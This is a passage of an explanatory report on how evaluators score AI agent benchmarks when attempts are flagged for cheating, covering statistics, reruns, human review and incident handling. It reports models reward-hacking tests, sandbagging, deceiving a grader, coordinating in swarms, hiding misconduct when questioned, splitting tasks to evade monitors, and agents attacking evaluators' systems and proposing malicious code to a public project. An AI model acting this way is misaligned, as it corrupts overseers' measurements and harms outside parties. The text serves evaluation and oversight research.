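Agents can also cheat and still fail, and the evaluator has to decide how to count those attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study published by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks with web search available. With a neutral prompt, the models cheated in 33.0% of all attempts, made up of 15.4% that passed and 17.6% that failed. Another 26.1% passed without cheating, for a total pass rate of 41.5%.

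The score is 26.1% if the cheated passes count as failures and 30.9% if the evaluator drops them. Dropping every attempt that involved cheating, including those that failed, raises it to 39.0%, almost as high as the original pass rate. An evaluator who writes only that "cheating attempts were excluded" could be reporting either of the last two scores.

The same ambiguity makes audits hard to compare. CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench was a share of all transcripts. An audit called Meerkat found cheating in 3.4% of Cybench transcripts, but Kouremetis points out that it examined only successful ones. The corresponding figures from the Dreadnode study are 15.4% of all transcripts and 37.1% of successful ones.

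Those gaps are too large to come from the choice of denominator. The prompt probably doesn't explain the difference from CAISI's result either, because CAISI also failed to tell agents they couldn't look up Cybench solutions online. More likely causes are the newer models and the ready-made search tools in the Dreadnode study.

### Three time horizons for one model

The treatment of cheating made an enormous difference when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would need. The results were:

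| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. This is possible because the time horizon comes from a curve that METR fits to the results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

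$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the horizon gives

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.6$, a value chosen only for illustration, a model that passes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. At a 70% pass rate the horizon is 66 hours, and at 85% it is 288 hours. Reclassifying a modest number of attempts at the longest tasks can therefore change the horizon from hours to weeks.

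METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours long, so the two higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol rely on extending the curve far beyond the data. Dropping the cheating attempts also left no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider even the 11.3-hour figure robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, based mainly on the general trend in AI progress and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and very little on the time-horizon test.

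### Reporting rules that change a ranking

How an evaluator counts flagged attempts can also change which model scores higher. Suppose models X and Y each make 100 attempts. X gets 30 honest passes and no flags, so it scores 30% under every rule. Y gets 28 honest passes and 20 flagged ones. Y beats X if the evaluator ignores the flags (48%) or excludes the flagged passes from the total (35%), but loses if the evaluator counts them as failures (28%).

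Masters and colleagues applied different reporting rules to the same saved results to measure how much the rules changed the scores. The largest difference was 20.9 percentage points, on MLE-Bench, where agents enter old machine-learning competitions. The submissions scored 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. On τ-bench, a test of tool use, switching graders changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

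None of these differences came from cheating flags, and requiring a gold medal is a much bigger change than reclassifying a few attempts. A comparison on SWE-bench Verified is closer to the problem of flags. Of two systems built on GPT-4o, one failed to submit a patch for 50 of the 500 tasks and the other for 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points if missing patches counted as failures and 13.3 points if those tasks were excluded.

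Rules had much less effect on simpler tests, changing scores by 1 point or less on a set of short programming problems and a set of science questions. Masters and colleagues suggest that agents' scores are more sensitive to the rules because evaluators have more decisions to make about what counts.

One proposed remedy is a "rollout card", a published bundle that contains the records of the attempts, the rule that produced the score, and a list of what the rule left out. A reader who disagrees with how an evaluator treated flagged attempts can use these records to recalculate the score. This would be a considerable change from current practice. In 31 entries of the accompanying audit of evaluation and training software, the software dropped failed attempts without showing how many.

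### Undetected cheats and best-of-n

A small number of undetected cheats can have a large effect when only the best of many attempts counts. In the Dreadnode study, 15.4% of attempts under the neutral prompt were cheated passes. A judge that caught 87% of them, as METR's best judge did with reward hacking, would leave undetected cheats in 2% of all attempts. They would add only 2 points to an ordinary pass rate. But if each of 50 independent attempts at a task has a 2% chance of being an undetected cheat, the chance that at least one is a cheat is

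$$1-0.98^{50} \approx 63.6\%$$

Under pass@50, a task that no agent could solve honestly would therefore count as solved almost two times out of three.

Best-of-n can have the same problem if the selector favours cheats. Suppose agents have to speed up a program and the evaluator keeps the fastest version. An honest agent might make the program three times faster. The agent in METR's transcript that altered the clock would appear to have made it about a thousand times faster, and would win any group it was in. Cheats like this would make up 2% of attempts but 63.6% of winners. If the evaluator chose at random instead, they would make up 2% of winners.

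This calculation assumes that each attempt cheats independently. If all 50 agents cheated undetected on 2% of tasks and none cheated on the rest, only 2% of the winners would be cheats. Copies of one model facing the same loophole probably fall between these two cases.

To keep the chance of an undetected cheat among 50 independent attempts below 5%, the evaluator would need undetected cheating to occur in fewer than about one in 975 attempts. Having a person check each winner may be more practical, since there is only one per task. If the winner cheated, the evaluator should remove that attempt and select again, because failing the whole task would discard any honest solutions among the other 49.

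### Less evidence than the number of attempts suggests

Sharing work also makes a score less precise, even if no agent cheats. If one agent's mistake or good idea reaches all the others, their results rise and fall together, so 100 attempts provide less evidence than 100 independent attempts would.

Suppose that the result of each attempt has variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair of attempts has the same correlation $r$. The variance of the average over $n$ attempts is

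$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

With independent attempts it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The $n$ correlated attempts are therefore worth only as much as this number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, 100 attempts carry as much information as about 3.3 independent ones. The standard error of a 30% pass rate rises from 4.6 percentage points to about 25. Launching more agents hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $1/r$, which is also about 3.3.

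The formula depends heavily on the assumption that every pair of agents is equally correlated. In a real run, some agents may exchange dozens of messages while others never read anything. If the 100 agents worked in 20 separate groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between groups, they would be worth about 45 independent attempts. Ten separate runs of ten agents, with the same correlation inside each run, would be worth about 27. Several small runs can therefore give a more precise score than one large run, although small swarms may behave differently from large ones.

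Attempts can be correlated without any contact between agents, because some tasks are easier than others for a given model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, the correlation between two attempts at the same task would be about 0.67. METR makes six attempts per task. With that correlation, six attempts would give only about as much information as 1.4 independent attempts about how GPT-5 does on tasks of this length.

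METR allows for this when it calculates confidence intervals. It repeatedly resamples its data, first choosing families of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts, so making many attempts at one task doesn't create false precision. It also gives tasks from large families less weight, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

These methods correct the margin of error, but they can't correct a score that cheating has raised. If a leaked answer lifted the pass rate from 30% to 60%, allowing for correlation would widen the interval around 60%. The evaluator would still have to find the affected attempts and decide how to count them.

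### Scores that are too low

Flags can also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose that 30 of 100 attempts pass, all of them honestly, and a judge wrongly flags 5% of honest passes. If flagged passes count as failures, the score will on average be 28.5% instead of 30%. The same judge can make a model that cheats a lot look more capable than it is. If only 10 of the 30 passes are honest and the judge catches 87% of the cheats, the score will on average be 12.1% instead of 10%.

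Preventing cheating can lower scores too. CAISI warns that if the rules forbid legitimate strategies, a test may not show what a model could do in realistic use. Its own agents used the internet mostly to install software packages. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline, but in hacking tests it still allows package installation and access to approved sites.

A model may also do badly on purpose. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for deliberate underperformance as well as cheating. An evaluator who reviews only passing attempts would miss deliberate underperformance, which is most likely to appear in failed ones.

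Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is worse depends on the purpose of the score. On a leaderboard, counting cheats as failures avoids giving credit for work that may be worthless. But if the evaluation is meant to show whether a model is dangerous, the same rule can be less cautious, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating. For that purpose, it is better to report results under several ways of counting cheats, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

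### How evaluators count flagged attempts

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide on any score changes. A full evaluation has about 1,000 attempts and takes at least one to two weeks, although running the attempts should take only about a day.

CAISI recommends that evaluators find and discard cheating attempts after the run if cheating is rare, and add a judge that automatically marks them as failures if it is common across many tasks. This is sensible within one evaluation, because the choice barely affects the score when cheating is rare. With 20 honest passes and one cheat in 100 attempts, dropping the cheat gives a score of 20.2%, and counting it as a failure gives 20%. When cheating is common, evaluators should use the same rule for every model they compare.

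AISI manually reviews transcripts for all of its published capability results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* states that, as far as AISI knows, those results contain no undetected cheating. It also says that this review slows evaluations and that cheating can sometimes invalidate them entirely, citing METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Terminal-Bench leaderboard counts flagged attempts as failures. SWE-bench publishes logs of submissions. CAISI notes that when users discovered that agents could read future fixes in the code's history, they could use these logs to check how much this had affected the rankings.

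Evaluators have no common standard for counting flagged attempts, so two of them could give different scores to identical transcripts. The difference may be small on a benchmark where few agents cheat, but readers can check this only if the evaluator reports the number of flagged attempts and how it counted them.

### Conduct in a run with no valid score

A run that can't measure an agent's skill can still show how the agent behaves. In one of its hacking tests, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI couldn't judge the agent's hacking skill from its failure, but it did learn how far the agent would go when stuck.

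Some evaluators build tasks that no agent can pass honestly, so that the pass rate measures only cheating. In an ordinary evaluation, a measure of conduct should count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. Kouremetis therefore reports each model's cheating rate separately from its honest pass rate.

METR would not stand behind any of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still reported that the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low number of flags could therefore mean either that a model behaved well or that it avoided detection.

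What a flag shows about an agent's conduct depends on what the agent had been told. The neutral prompt in the Dreadnode study contained no rule against looking up solutions, so a flag showed that a pass was invalid but not that the agent had disobeyed an instruction. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% of attempts to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, which is much better evidence that a model will break an explicit rule.

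AISI found cheating in every model it examined and no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the detected rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 attempts per model. If the attempts were independent, that gap would be hard to explain by chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which had a detected rate of 11.4%, could easily be chance. Any correlation between attempts at the same task would make both comparisons less certain.

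Behavior in a coordinated run is harder to attribute to the model, because agents influence one another. In Vaid's experiments, copies of the same model cheated far more often after seeing an accepted cheat than when working alone. A swarm's cheating rate might therefore be very different if the same agents worked separately.

Researchers can also use transcripts from a void run to answer questions the evaluator didn't think to ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed 4,855 attempts from a safety test in which the agent's written response had counted as safe. In 1,002 of them, the agent had used a tool in a forbidden way, and in nearly all of those it had refused the harmful request in writing. They could discover this only because the original researchers had published records of the agents' actions as well as their replies.

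## Recording and acting on flags at both levels

When an agent is flagged for cheating, the evaluator needs to determine what the agent did and whether the run still measures what the evaluator wanted to know. If an agent unknowingly uses a leaked answer, its pass is unsound even though it hasn't misbehaved. An agent can also misbehave without raising the score, by trying to cheat and failing. An evaluator who records the two findings separately can act on one before settling the other.

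Official guidance does not yet appear to explain how to record and act on flags at both levels. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agentic evaluations from its scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by the end of March 2026 on draft voluntary practices for testing language models. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI on building and validating tools that review transcripts.

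*RSI-Master* (2026), which evaluates agents that run experiments to improve AI models, has the closest thing to a two-level rule in use. If a submission involved cheating, its score doesn't count, but the submission stays in the total. If the cheating affected shared data or the evaluator, every affected submission is invalid and the whole research run gets a flag. One agent makes all the submissions in a run, so the rule doesn't have to divide blame among agents.

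In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't really solve the task, and a "violation" only if there is also evidence that it deliberately exploited the evaluation.

An evaluator could build a two-level procedure from parts like these:

| Element | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Publish full records with the score | Proposed, and tested on existing results | Masters and colleagues |
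| Have people confirm flags | In use | CAISI, *RSI-Master* |
| Separate unsound passes from violations | Tested | Luo and colleagues |
| Trace which agents wrote and read each message | Used in one investigation | METR |
| Flag the run if shared data or graders are affected | In use | *RSI-Master* |
| Report scores by exposure | No published example | None |
| Repair tasks, then rerun and re-audit them | Tested in three cases | Luo and colleagues |
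| Escalate unauthorised coordination as an incident | Planned | OpenAI |
| Reward agents for identifying broken tasks | Planned | OpenAI |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination.

### From records to a finding on the run

The evaluator first preserves the records. In the format that Masters and colleagues propose, these show which agent took each action, what the environment returned and which steps depended on others. A crash or cancellation appears as an entry instead of leaving a gap. If the evaluator can't publish everything, they state in the record what is missing and why.

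Each agent also needs its own login for any shared service. Until early July, many of OpenAI's agents used one shared credential for the server that supplied their software packages, so the credential alone could not show which agent had acted there.

Next, the evaluator confirms the flag. A grader can do this for known tricks by running the code under stricter conditions, as Hu and colleagues did. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a broader check on where an answer came from. Software looks for each value of the answer in the output of commands the agent ran, in the material it was given or read, and in the text it typed. A correct value that the agent typed in, but that no command computed, suggests cheating. An agent that worked out a short answer in its reasoning could leave a similar record, so a model judge reviews unclear cases.

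Luo and colleagues presume that a pass is legitimate. To call it a violation, they require evidence of a specific way of bypassing or deceiving the evaluation, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. One judge gives a verdict. If the first judge accepts the pass, a second looks for a violation without knowing that verdict. If the first judge rejects the pass, the second sees the reasons and checks whether the evidence supports them. Another model settles disagreements, which changed the result in 7.9% of cases.

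Once the flag is confirmed, the evaluator uses the timed log of who wrote and read what to assign roles and mark which agents were exposed. Roles and exposure should be kept separate. *RSI-Master* counts a submission as hacked if cheating affected it or any of the saved models it was built from. That is a sensible test of whether a result is sound, but if several agents had contributed, an agent that innocently built on a tainted model would get the same mark as the one that tainted it.

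The finding on the run needs its own evidence. Anderson writes that, as far as he knows, all current monitoring protocols examine agents' transcripts individually. Agents can defeat such monitoring by dividing a forbidden job into harmless-looking parts. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers gave each part to a different Claude subagent.

If the logs are complete, the evaluator can record the run as independent or coordinated. A run is also contaminated if a cheat reached agents other than the one that found it. If the logs have gaps, the evaluator may have to record that the run can't be classified.

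### A run of 100 agents

Suppose an evaluator gives each of 100 agents a different task. The agents are supposed to work alone, but they can all write to a shared folder. One agent discovers how to fool the grader on any task and leaves instructions in the folder. Reviewers confirm cheating flags on six agents and find in the logs that another 30 opened the instructions before submitting.

| Group | Agents | Passes | Pass rate |
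|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| Exposed but not flagged | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Unexposed | 64 | 20 | 31.3% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The raw score is 40%. An agent-only rule counts the five flagged passes as failures, which lowers the score to 35%, but it treats all 15 unflagged passes by exposed agents as sound. A run-only rule voids the whole run, leaving no score and discarding even the 20 passes by agents that never saw the instructions.

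In the two-level record, the pass rate is 31.3% for the unexposed agents and between 20% and 35% for all 100 agents. Both ends of that range count flagged passes as failures. The lower end also counts every other pass by an exposed agent as a failure, while the upper end counts those passes as sound.

Without the leak, the whole group might have scored higher or lower than 31.3%. If the exposed agents had passed at the same rate, they would have earned about nine passes, for a total of 29%. But agents that are stuck may be more likely to search a shared folder, as seems to have happened in July. If the exposed agents had harder tasks and an honest pass rate of 10%, the total would be 23%. If they found the folder because they were more thorough, the total could be closer to 35%.

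The exposed agents' higher pass rate isn't proof that they cheated, either. With groups this small, a gap as large as 50% versus 31.3% would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The 31.3% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 43% even if the attempts were independent.

The evaluator can replace the range with a better estimate by rerunning the 30 exposed tasks with fresh agents that cannot reach the folder or use the trick. If nine of the reruns pass, the score is 29%, with the six flagged attempts still counted as failures.

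All 30 tasks need a rerun, including the 15 that the exposed agents failed. Suppose a fresh agent has a 30% chance of passing each task. Rerunning all 30 gives nine passes on average, but rerunning only the 15 that the exposed agents passed gives 4.5, because the other 15 still count as failures.

Isolated reruns make sense here because the agents were supposed to work alone. If the evaluator had wanted to know what 100 agents could do together, they would have had to close the loophole and repeat the whole run.

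### Score, training data, reruns and incident reports

With both findings, the evaluator can make four decisions separately, starting with how to report the score. Counting flagged passes as failures may understate what the agents could have done honestly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, Luo and colleagues found violations by Claude Fable 5 on 36 of the 49 tasks they compared. Its successor, Fable 5.1, passed 24 of those 36 tasks, with at most four confirmed violations. Many of the tasks on which Fable 5 cheated were clearly within reach of a closely related model, although the two models' test conditions may have differed. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator in the worked example should therefore raise the top of the range to at least 40%.

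Training needs a different rule, because an unsound pass can teach a model to cheat even if the agent that earned it did nothing wrong. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library. It found a way into the environment that held the library and copied the answer. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

In the worked run, a developer could penalise the six flagged attempts and leave the 30 exposed ones out of training. Excluding the exposed attempts would avoid both rewarding a hidden cheat and punishing an agent that may have been honest. Researchers have tested penalties and filtering separately, but apparently not together. Published accounts of a breach can also enter training data. Anderson expects this to happen with accounts of the July swarm. He thinks repeated incidents could reinforce the tendency to form swarms, but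 doesn't expect a large effect from this one.

Before rerunning a task, the evaluator has to repair it. When Luo and colleagues replayed a recorded cheat against a patched task, the cheat failed, but agents could still reach the same protected information by another route. So besides replaying the cheat, they run fresh attempts and audit any new passes by the original standard. In their three case studies, no attempt reached the protected information after the final patch, and all the new passes were legitimate. If no attempt passes legitimately after a repair, they report the task as sealed but not yet validated, since the patch may have made the task impossible.

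An incident report is necessary if agents affected people or systems outside the evaluation, whatever happens to the score. When AISI discovered in July that an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project, it stopped all related attempts and isolated the machines within an hour. It then reviewed all 122 attempts and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI acted on the whole evaluation while it investigated, but attributed the conduct to particular attempts. It also notified GitHub and the other affected parties, published its findings and arranged to work with METR on an outside review.

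A serious incident can also prompt a search of earlier runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. After four incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

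Outside evaluators may not be free to disclose what they find. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It is better to agree on disclosure terms before a run, when neither side knows the results. Evaluators may also have good reasons to withhold details. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI safety institute favours as much transparency as possible but would withhold material such as sensitive hacking data.

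### Thresholds and human review

*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect reward hacking, prompts the detector for the probability that the user would want a flag. The prompt's definition of reward hacking ranges from tampering with tests to flattering the evaluator. A probability of 80% could therefore refer to very different conduct, so the record should also include the type of cheating.

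A low threshold is suitable for choosing which transcripts people read, and a higher standard for deciding consequences. In the worked run, if the other 94 agents were honest, a judge with METR's 5% false flag rate would wrongly flag about five of them. Reviewers would have about 11 transcripts to read, which is manageable. They could throw out the false flags before anyone acted on them.

Reviewers should also read some unflagged transcripts. In *RSI-Master*, people recheck every hack that the model auditor identifies, but the paper doesn't report how often they agree with it or mention a similar check on the submissions it cleared. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. But if reviewers read 20 random unflagged passes and find no cheating, the true rate among such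 passes could still be about 14%. In the worked run, reading all 15 passes by exposed agents would be more useful.

Human reviewers also disagree. In the study by Luo and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 passes as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34 (87%), but one label was so common that they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. One reviewer was consistently harsher, so they seem to have differed mainly on how much evidence to require. The automated judges agreed with the reviewers on all 31 cases where both reviewers gave the same detailed label, but those were probably the easier cases.

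Disagreements between reviewers can help improve the rules. CAISI looked for cases where its reviewer models disagreed and used them to rewrite unclear instructions. It also recommends saving human labels so that evaluators can test later versions against them. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps people decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

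Exposure also needs a threshold. Opening the instructions clearly counts, but an agent that listed the folder's contents may have seen only a file name. A broad definition is safer for deciding what to rerun, and it harms nobody if exposure carries no penalty. Suppose the log couldn't rule out exposure for 10 of the 64 agents counted as unexposed, and four of the 10 had passed. Moving them to the exposed group would change the unexposed pass rate only from 31.3% to 29.6%, but would lower the bottom of the range from 20% to 16%.

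### What agents should know

Agents should know the rules in advance, since some cheating comes from unclear instructions. CAISI revised its prompt for one hacking benchmark to tell agents that they must use the specified vulnerability and that achieving the same effect another way will count as a failure. This makes a later flag easier to interpret, because the agent had been told the shortcut wasn't allowed.

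Explaining how the grader detects cheating is riskier. The July agents used what they knew about the ExploitGym judge to plan how to deceive it. CAISI suggests adding scoring checks that agents don't know about, such as tests with different values. An evaluator could therefore publish the rules and consequences but keep some checks private. Keeping checks private is harder with a public benchmark, because agents may be able to read the paper that describes the grader.

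Telling an agent about a flag during the run could remove its reason to avoid further breaches, so pausing the agent would be safer than letting it continue knowing about the flag. Removing the cheat from the shared folder may also help, since Vaid's agents often copied cheats even when they were marked as rejected in the record.

Agents also need a way to say that a task looks broken. In some of AISI's attempts, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to wrongly believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI is adding checks that the intended solution works, but evaluators won't catch every mistake. They could let agents report a task as broken, and record the attempt as neither a pass nor a fail until a person has checked the report.

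Giving credit for every report would encourage agents to abandon hard tasks. If a report earned 0.3 of a pass, an agent with less than a 30% chance of passing would do better to report the task than to attempt it. So it is better to credit only reports that turn out to be right, and to let agents whose reports are wrong go back to work without a penalty.

A reporting option won't replace monitoring. Vaid's agents could stop and explain that a test was faulty, but many cheated anyway. When AISI asked models about their behaviour after they had tried to cheat, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

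### When to void a run

No published rule appears to specify how much coordination should void a run. Whether the evaluator can still separate sound results from unsound ones is a more useful test than the number of agents involved. A few agents can spoil every result by changing a shared grader, while hundreds can exchange messages without affecting the rest.

In the worked run they can, because the logs show which 64 agents never opened the instructions. Voiding the score would be justified if the first agent had altered the grader, since even the unexposed agents' passes might then be wrong. It would also be justified if the folder had no record of who opened what, or if the agents had submitted one joint answer that relied on the cheat. If only five agents had stayed unexposed, their results could be sound but would be very weak evidence about the other 95.

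Unauthorised contact between agents can spoil a measurement even without cheating. If agents that were supposed to work alone share honest solutions, their passes do not show what each could do by itself. The evaluator could then report the passes as a team result or rerun the tasks in isolation.

OpenAI now expects its staff to stop a run if they can't quickly rule out a severe alert. Stopping a run requires less evidence than voiding its score, because a mistaken pause loses some time while wrongly voiding a score may discard good results. OpenAI is also developing a list of warning signs that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, and plans to specify who can stop an activity and who can approve restarting it. In July, evidence of the message board had not reached the leaders responsible for incident response, so a rule for voiding or stopping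 runs would not have helped unless someone had also passed on the warning.

Even if the score is void, the evaluator should keep the records of what each agent did.

### The case for simpler rules

An agent-only rule takes much less work. In the worked run, the evaluator would have to confirm and defend six findings, each based mainly on one transcript. The two-level record also requires a reliable log of what all 100 agents read, a decision about each exposed agent and 30 reruns. If the agents are isolated, the extra work doesn't change the score, because no agent was exposed. An agent-only rule is therefore a good choice for independent runs, provided the evaluator has checked that the agents are isolated.

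It may also lead to fewer disputes. Terminal-Bench lets submitters challenge a flag, and both sides can read the same transcript. A dispute over exposure is harder to settle because it may depend on a missing log entry or on whether a file name gave away the cheat. Leaderboards also need one number to rank entries, and a range of 20% to 35% could overlap with several competitors' ranges.

A run-only rule avoids the work of deciding which agents were responsible, which can be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free API credits to investigate the July incident, or about $300 for each of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, as well as six days of its investigators' time on site. Those transcripts were exceptionally long, so an ordinary investigation should cost much less. Still, starting again is reasonable if repeating a run costs less than finding out which results are sound.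 The rule also gives submitters less to argue about once the evaluator has confirmed a breach, because it doesn't depend on which agent did what.

An evaluator who voids flagged runs and repeats them until one produces no flags will favour runs in which the grader missed the cheating. The evaluator should therefore fix the loophole before each new run and report how many runs they voided. A rule that acts only on whole runs would also have to require confirmed flags, because false flags would otherwise void most large honest runs.

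The choice can also depend on what the score is for. The French AI evaluation institute, in advice that AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators with limited resources start by asking which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. If a company would add safeguards only for a model that scored above 50%, it could act on the range of 20% to 35% without any reruns. If the cutoff were 30%, the reruns would be worth doing because they could change the decision.
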